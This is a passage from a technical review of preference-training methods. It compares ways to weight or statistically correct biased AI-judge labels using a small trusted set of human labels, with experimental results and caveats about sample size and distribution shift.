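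Across the judges tested, accuracy correlated at only 0.22 to 0.38 with the performance of the resulting policies, while the share of verdicts that were both correct and well reasoned correlated at 0.92 to 0.96. These figures come from a handful of judges, several closely related, so the exact values may not hold elsewhere.

Training a judge only to give correct verdicts can make its reasons worse. For Qwen3-14B, this training raised accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 74.1% to 75.5%, but it also raised the share of correct verdicts that had unsound reasons from 40.0% to 46.9%. Lai and colleagues then rewarded the judge only when both its verdict and its reasons were right. Policies trained with this judge averaged 61.7 on eight benchmarks, while those trained with the verdict-only judge averaged 59.4. The policy averaged 53.9 before training.

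HyPER's effect on policies is less clear. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) notes that HyPER's experiments covered reward models and best-of-n selection but not policy training. It trains policies with DPO on a mixture of human and AI labels, and chooses the human labels to improve how well the resulting policy serves people with different preferences.

The findings on reasons suggest that people could contribute more than a choice between two answers. HelpSteer3, for example, includes written human critiques alongside its preferences. Liu and colleagues had a related idea late in their project. They thought it might be better to have language models describe how the two answers in each pair differ, then use those descriptions to decide which pairs to label first. Doing this for millions of comparisons would have cost too much.

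## Weighting and correcting AI labels with a small trusted sample

Choosing carefully which comparisons humans label gets more out of a small labeling budget, but the developer must still combine those labels with a much larger set of AI labels. If every label counts equally, the AI labels can outweigh the human ones where the two conflict. Training on the human labels last avoids this, but a few labels may not undo what the model has already learned from the AI labels.

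Two methods from 2026 use a small trusted sample to adjust the influence of the AI labels. One weights each comparison based on how training on it changes the model's performance on the trusted sample. The other measures the gap between AI and trusted labels on the sample and subtracts it from the training loss.

### Human and Gemini labels for the same comparisons

*High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (Driss, Frick and colleagues, 2026) used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to choose the better answer in each of 155,577 comparisons from Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena. The model's choice matched the Arena user's vote 68% of the time.

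They then trained small reward models on 45,000 of the human labels, on Gemini's labels for 110,000 other comparisons, and on both sets together. The Gemini set was larger because its labels were cheaper. They tested the models on 547 unseen votes, also from Arena, on difficult, specialised requests.

Without weighting, the 45,000 human labels gave the lowest test loss, and the 110,000 Gemini labels gave a much higher one. The mixture gave a lower loss than Gemini's labels alone, but no lower than the human labels alone. With learned weights, the loss from Gemini's labels came much closer to the loss from the human labels, and the mixture gave the lowest loss of all.

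Gemini's poor result without weighting doesn't prove that its errors are systematic. If its labels were Arena votes with 32% flipped at random, 110,000 of them would be only about as useful as 14,000 unflipped votes, because random errors at that rate multiply the number of labels needed by 7.6. The comparison also favours the human labels, because the test labels are votes from the same website. Random errors would also make a reward model underconfident, which raises its loss even when it ranks answers correctly. This would not affect best-of-n selection, which depends only on the ranking.

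Weighting also improved the reward models trained only on human labels. So some of the mixture's gain probably came from emphasising comparisons similar to the specialised requests in the test, rather than from dealing with Gemini's errors.

### Learning a weight for each comparison

Driss and colleagues multiply each comparison's loss ℓᵢ by a weight wᵢ that can't be negative:

weighted loss = w₁ℓ₁ + w₂ℓ₂ + … + wₙℓₙ

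Every weight starts at 1. The procedure then repeats four steps:

1. Train the reward model on the weighted loss for a stretch, typically 5% to 10% of a full run.
2. Measure its loss on the trusted set.
3. Calculate how that loss would have changed if each weight had been slightly larger.
4. Raise each weight whose increase would have reduced the trusted loss, and lower the others.

After each full run, the reward model returns to its starting point, but the weights carry over.

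For a stretch of a single update, the third step is simple. Let gᵢ be the gradient of comparison i's loss, G the gradient of the trusted loss and η the size of the update. Increasing wᵢ then changes the trusted loss at a rate of

−η gᵢ · G

A comparison therefore gains weight if the update it produces also improves the reward model's predictions on the trusted set. When the calculation covers a longer stretch of training, it tracks this effect through every update. This takes more computation, but Driss and colleagues found that using only single updates gave significantly worse results.

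Weights can correct a bias without changing any labels. An AI judge might pick the longer answer in 70% of pairs, for example, when people pick it in 55%. Giving the judge's labels for longer answers a weight of 0.52 and its other labels a weight of 1 lowers the weighted share for longer answers to 55%. But a weight can only reduce a wrong label's influence, not reverse the label. If the judge always picked the longer answer, no weighting of its labels could teach the reward model that people sometimes prefer the shorter one.

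The largest reported improvement came from using a trusted set of mathematics, science and programming comparisons, labeled by qualified people or by checks of correctness. Ordinary training on all the Arena votes gave a test loss of 0.663, hardly better than the 0.693 from guessing. Weighting reduced it to 0.557. In another test, the researchers added 10,000 comparisons that Arena had flagged as coming from bots or adversarial users, and weighting made up for the damage in almost all cases.

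Keeping some comparisons and discarding the rest worked less well than weighting them. The best of three existing selection methods reached a test loss of 0.619 on the science set, against 0.578 for weighting in the same experiment. Strict selection could also introduce a bias toward shorter answers. When one method kept only its top 10% of comparisons, the shorter answer had won in 81% of them, compared with 40% of the full data. The reward model trained on that 10% had a test loss of 1.74, far worse than guessing.

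On 77,000 human votes, weighting needed about 58 GPU-hours to beat every method that used less compute, even with a reward model of only half a billion parameters. However, a developer can reuse the weights, since those from the small model also improved reward models with up to 7 billion parameters. The researchers also learned a rule that calculates a weight from a numerical representation of the question and both answers. A rule learned from 45,000 Arena votes still helped when applied to all 155,577 votes.

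The trusted data can also be used to choose weights for a goal other than low loss, such as a reward model whose average scores rank language models in the same order as Arena's votes. Across nine tests on language models left out of training, the median rank correlation was 0.83 without weights, 0.88 with weights chosen for low loss, and 0.95 with weights chosen for the ranking. Training the reward model directly on the ranking worked worse than ordinary training.

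Zhang, Zhang and colleagues had already learned weights for preference data in *DORM*. Their method sets initial weights from the model's uncertainty and its disagreement with the labels, then adjusts them to improve performance on separate validation data. Driss and colleagues mainly add longer training stretches and transfer to new data and larger models. Driss and colleagues did not train a policy with any of their reward models, so it remains unknown whether weighting makes a policy less likely to exploit the reward model.

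### Whether to train on the trusted labels

A developer with trusted labels could also train on them directly. Driss and colleagues compared three options using about 33,000 Arena votes and up to 6,796 trusted comparisons from the science set. The options were to train on all the trusted comparisons, use all of them to choose weights, or use 250 to choose weights and train on the rest.

The split gave the lowest test loss at every budget, from a quarter of the trusted comparisons (about 1,700) to all of them. So a few hundred trusted labels were more useful for choosing weights than for extra training. It is less clear how the split compares with staged training, because the paper describes direct training on the trusted comparisons both as fine-tuning and as ordinary training.

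Using the same trusted labels repeatedly can cause overfitting. In one experiment, the method adjusted 155,577 weights to fit only 3,000 trusted comparisons. The first few adjustments improved the test loss, but later ones fitted peculiarities of the trusted set and made it worse. The experiment kept another 100 comparisons aside to decide when to stop. The rule for calculating weights has only 4,609 adjustable numbers, so it may be less prone to overfitting.

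### A small bias that fine-tuning can't remove

Driss and colleagues also prove that, in a simple model, fine-tuning on a few good labels can leave a bias that reweighting removes. The bias can be arbitrarily small.

The proof uses linear regression, which predicts a number by multiplying each feature by a coefficient and adding up the results. The correct label is the value of feature 1. A cheap labeller gets about half the items exactly right. On the rest, it adds a small amount δ when feature 2 is positive and subtracts δ when it is negative, although feature 2 doesn't affect the correct label.

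A model trained on all the cheap labels learns the right coefficient for feature 1 but a wrong one, about 0.4δ, for feature 2. Adding cheap labels makes the estimate for feature 2 more precise but doesn't correct it.

Fine-tuning on correct labels should bring the wrong coefficient down to zero. However, the model also has a very large number of weak, irrelevant features, more than it has training examples. It can fit a few correct labels perfectly by adjusting the coefficients of these features, in effect memorising the labels. Part of the wrong coefficient then remains. With m correct labels, the share of the bias's original loss that survives is at least

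(λ / (λ + m))²

where λ is the combined variance of the weak features. If λ = 1, ten correct labels leave at least 1/121 of that loss, and a thousand leave about a millionth. If λ = 100, ten correct labels leave at least 83%. Fine-tuning on a fixed number of good labels therefore never removes the loss completely, but what remains may be too small to matter.

Reweighting uses the correct labels only to choose among the cheap ones. In the proof, it tries every subset of the cheap labels of a given size, trains a model on each, and keeps the model with the lowest loss on the correct labels. Some subsets contain only items that the cheap labeller got right, and models trained on these don't learn to use feature 2. As the number of cheap labels grows, the chosen model's loss falls to zero. Four correct labels are enough for this because the candidate models differ in only two coefficients that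 matter.

This result depends on strong assumptions. The chosen subset must contain less than half of the cheap labels, so that there are enough perfectly correct ones to fill it. The search must find the best possible subset, which is impossible with real datasets, and the practical method isn't guaranteed to find it. Fine-tuning must continue until the model fits the correct labels exactly. The theorem shows that a small trusted set can sometimes be more useful for choosing cheap labels than as training data, which agrees with the experiment on splitting the labels. It doesn't show how much bias fine-tuning leaves in a real reward model.

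### Subtracting the judge's error from the loss

Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, correct the training loss directly. Their method needs some checked pairs, which have both an AI label and a target label. For each checked pair, it calculates the loss once with each label. The corrected loss is

average loss on the AI-labelled pairs − average over checked pairs of (loss with AI label − loss with target label)

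If the checked pairs are a random sample of the same kind of pairs, the loss with AI labels has the same expected value in both places and cancels out, leaving only the expected loss with target labels. This holds for any settings of the model, however bad the judge is.

The same arithmetic works for a simple percentage. Suppose the AI prefers the longer answer in 70% of a large set of pairs. On the checked sample, the AI prefers it in 68% of pairs and people prefer it in 55%. The AI's estimated error is 13 percentage points, so the corrected figure is 70 − 13 = 57%. For a reward model that scores only length, the correction would reduce the score gap between longer and shorter answers from 0.85 to 0.28.

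The corrected figure differs from the 55% that people gave because the method adjusts for a chance difference between the checked sample and the full set. Based on the AI labels, a slightly smaller share of pairs in the sample have a good longer answer, 68% against 70% in the full set. This adjustment reduces the error from having a small sample, and the target labels remove the bias in the AI labels.

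This approach has been called prediction-powered inference since 2023. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *No Free Lunch* that, when estimating an average, it is the same as the difference estimator, a much older method in survey sampling.

In preference training, the correction has a simple form. When the two labels on a checked pair agree, the losses are equal and the correction is zero. When they disagree, let d be the gap between the two scores in favour of the target label's winner. The correction is then

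log σ(−d) − log σ(d) = −d

Each extra point of gap therefore reduces the loss on that pair by one, however large the gap already is. An ordinary label stops widening the gap once the reward model ranks the pair the same way, but this correction keeps widening it. Only the loss on similar AI-labelled pairs limits this effect. With few checked pairs, a flexible model could reduce its loss by memorising the corrections instead of learning the bias behind them.

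### Results on summaries

Xia and colleagues applied the correction to DPO, whose loss has the same form, calling it DB-DPO. They also developed DIPO, which does not assume the Bradley-Terry model. The judge compares the policy's new answers with the starting model's, and DIPO uses the checked pairs to correct the resulting win rate. A variant, DIPO+, adds a second term based only on the target labels.

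The main test used 14,764 Reddit posts, and 20% of the training labels were target labels. These came from Claude Haiku 5.5, which stood in for human labellers. The researchers biased the judge, the weaker model Qwen3-1.7B, by making it choose the longer summary whenever the lengths differed by more than 4.5 words. The judge agreed with the target labels 63% of the time.

The table shows how often two models preferred the policy's summaries to reference summaries. Haiku provided the target labels, while GPT-6 Luna was not used in training.

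| Method in Xia and colleagues | Haiku | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, mixed labels | 71.8% | 71.9% |
| DPO, corrected (DB-DPO) | 74.6% | 74.1% |
| DPO, all target labels | 81.6% | 77.2% |
| Uncorrected counterpart of DIPO | 65.6% | 67.7% |
| DIPO | 69.8% | 67.0% |
| DIPO+ | 75.8% | 72.2% |
| The same approach, all target labels | 78.3% | 77.2% |

With Haiku as the judge, correcting DPO consistently closed a little over a quarter of the gap between mixed labels and target labels. The correction also reduced the number of target labels needed. Corrected DPO with 10% target labels won 73.4% of Haiku's comparisons, slightly more than the 72.5% for uncorrected DPO with 30%. With GPT-6 Luna as the judge, these two policies were about equal.

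DIPO helped less consistently. With GPT-6 Luna as the judge, the uncorrected version did slightly better, and with 30% target labels it did clearly better, at 68.8% to 63.5%. DIPO+ did better under both judges, but its extra term doubles the weight of preferences relative to the drift penalty, which has the same effect as halving the penalty. Some of its gain may therefore come from letting the policy move further from the starting model.

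Xia and colleagues also corrected a judge that favoured the first answer on film reviews and one that favoured its own style in dialogue. Corrected DPO did better than training on mixed labels in both cases, though the dialogue gains were within the margin of error. Each result comes from a single training run. The researchers did not train a policy on the 20% of target labels alone, so the experiments don't test whether correcting the AI labels is better than discarding them.

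### A test with human labels and images

*Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) includes the missing comparison and uses real human labels. The researchers trained two image generators, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the larger SDXL, on pairs of images. People labelled 1,250 pairs, and Qwen2.5-VL, a model that reads both images and text, labelled another 3,750. The table gives average scores from PickScore, a model that predicts which images people prefer.

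| Training labels in Pham and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| 1,250 human | 21.76 | 22.57 |
| 1,250 human and 3,750 AI, mixed | 21.71 | 22.61 |
| 1,250 human and 3,750 AI, corrected | 21.91 | 22.83 |
| 5,000 human | 21.88 | 22.84 |

Simply adding the AI labels made little difference, while correcting them matched the result of using four times as many human labels. In blind comparisons of the images, excluding ties, people preferred the model trained on corrected labels to the one trained on mixed labels 54% of the time overall and 57% for visual quality. However, they preferred the model trained on 5,000 human labels to the one trained on corrected labels 54% of the time, so PickScore may slightly overstate how close those two models are.

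The correction helps most when the judge is biased. In these experiments, the AI labels agreed with people on about 83% of pairs. On a second dataset, where they agreed on 93%, the correction improved PickScore by only 0.02 to 0.03.

Correction also works less well when the judge was trained on the checked labels. When the image model labelled pairs itself after training on the human labels, correction raised the score by only 0.05, compared with 0.20 when Qwen2.5-VL was the judge. A judge may have memorised the checked labels, which would make it look far more accurate on those pairs than it is on the rest. In the length example, if such a judge favoured the longer answer in 56% of the checked pairs but 70% of the rest, the correction would be only one point. A developer should therefore use an outside judge or keep the checked pairs out of the judge's training.

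### Too few checked pairs

The correction is right on average, but a small checked sample can make it very noisy. Suppose people have checked 100 pairs in the length example. The 55% figure from their labels alone has a standard error of 5.0 percentage points. If the judge agrees with people on 80% of the pairs, the corrected figure of 57% has a smaller standard error, 4.3 points. If they agree on only 68%, as in the Arena data, the standard error rises to 5.5 points, and the developer would do better to ignore the AI labels.

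A common remedy is to apply only part of the adjustment:

estimate = human share on checked pairs + c × (AI share on all pairs − AI share on checked pairs)

Setting c = 1 gives the full correction, and setting c = 0 ignores the AI labels. In the example with 68% agreement, the best value of c is about 0.37, which gives an estimate of 55.7% with a standard error of 4.7 points.

However, the developer has to estimate c from the same few checked pairs. Mani and colleagues show that this can cost more than it gains. For normally distributed data, the correlation between AI and human labels must be greater than

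1 / √(n − 2)

where n is the number of checked items. That is 0.24 for 20 items and 0.10 for 102. A safer version, which estimates c on one half of the items and applies it to the other, needs a correlation of 0.35 with 20 items. Without this precaution, the method can also seem more certain than it should. In a test on protein data with 20 checked items, its confidence intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time.

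These thresholds apply to a single average. A reward model has to learn how the judge's error varies between types of question and answer, and each type may have few checked pairs even when the total is in the thousands. The theory of Xia and colleagues suggests that a better judge can partly make up for a shortage of checked pairs. In their bound on the policy's error, the part due to the checked sample depends on the judge's disagreement rate divided by the number of checked pairs, so halving the disagreement rate reduces that part as much as doubling the sample.

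### Checked pairs that differ from the training data

Most methods of this kind assume that people check a random sample, or at least one chosen without looking at earlier preferences, as *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes. This conflicts with the advice to send people the comparisons that a judge is likely to get wrong. If people checked only pairs with very different lengths, the AI might favour the longer answer in 85% of them and people in 50%. Subtracting this 35-point gap from the AI's 70% rate across all pairs would give 35%, and the reward model would learn to prefer short answers.

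A developer can avoid this by recording each pair's chance of selection and weighting the pair by the inverse of that chance. A pair with a 20% chance would count four times as much as one with an 80% chance. Pham and colleagues prove that their method converges to the right answer if these chances are known, however inaccurate the judge is. But every kind of pair needs some chance of selection. A search that retrieves only pairs similar to known errors leaves out other pairs, and weighting can't correct for their absence.

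Xia and colleagues faced a similar problem because their target labels covered summaries from an existing dataset, while the AI labels covered summaries from their own model. They trained a classifier to estimate how much more common each kind of pair was in the AI-labelled data, and weighted the checked pairs accordingly. With Haiku as the judge, this raised corrected DPO's win rate by only 0.6 points, within the margin of error. They limited the weights to between 0.8 and 1.25 to reduce noise, so a pair that should have had a weight of 3 got at most 1.25.

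The mismatch grows as training changes the policy's answers. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) and *Ultra-DPO* (2026) both describe this problem for reward models. A correction estimated on the old answers may poorly predict the judge's errors on new ones.

In DIPO, the judge compares fresh answers from the current policy, but the correction still comes from the original checked pairs. In theory, those pairs should gain weight as the policy becomes more likely to produce similar answers, but the limit of 1.25 applies here too, even if the policy has made an answer a hundred times more likely. This limit may be one reason DIPO's results are uneven, although widening the limits to between 0.7 and 1.43 made the results slightly worse.

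Larger weights make the correction depend more on a few examples. If a kind of answer makes up 2% of 1,000 checked examples and the policy now produces it half the time, the correction for half of the policy's output depends on 20 examples. A preference rate estimated from 20 labels has a standard error of about 11 percentage points. Fresh human labels on the policy's new answers, like those Ziegler and colleagues collected, would avoid this problem but cost more.
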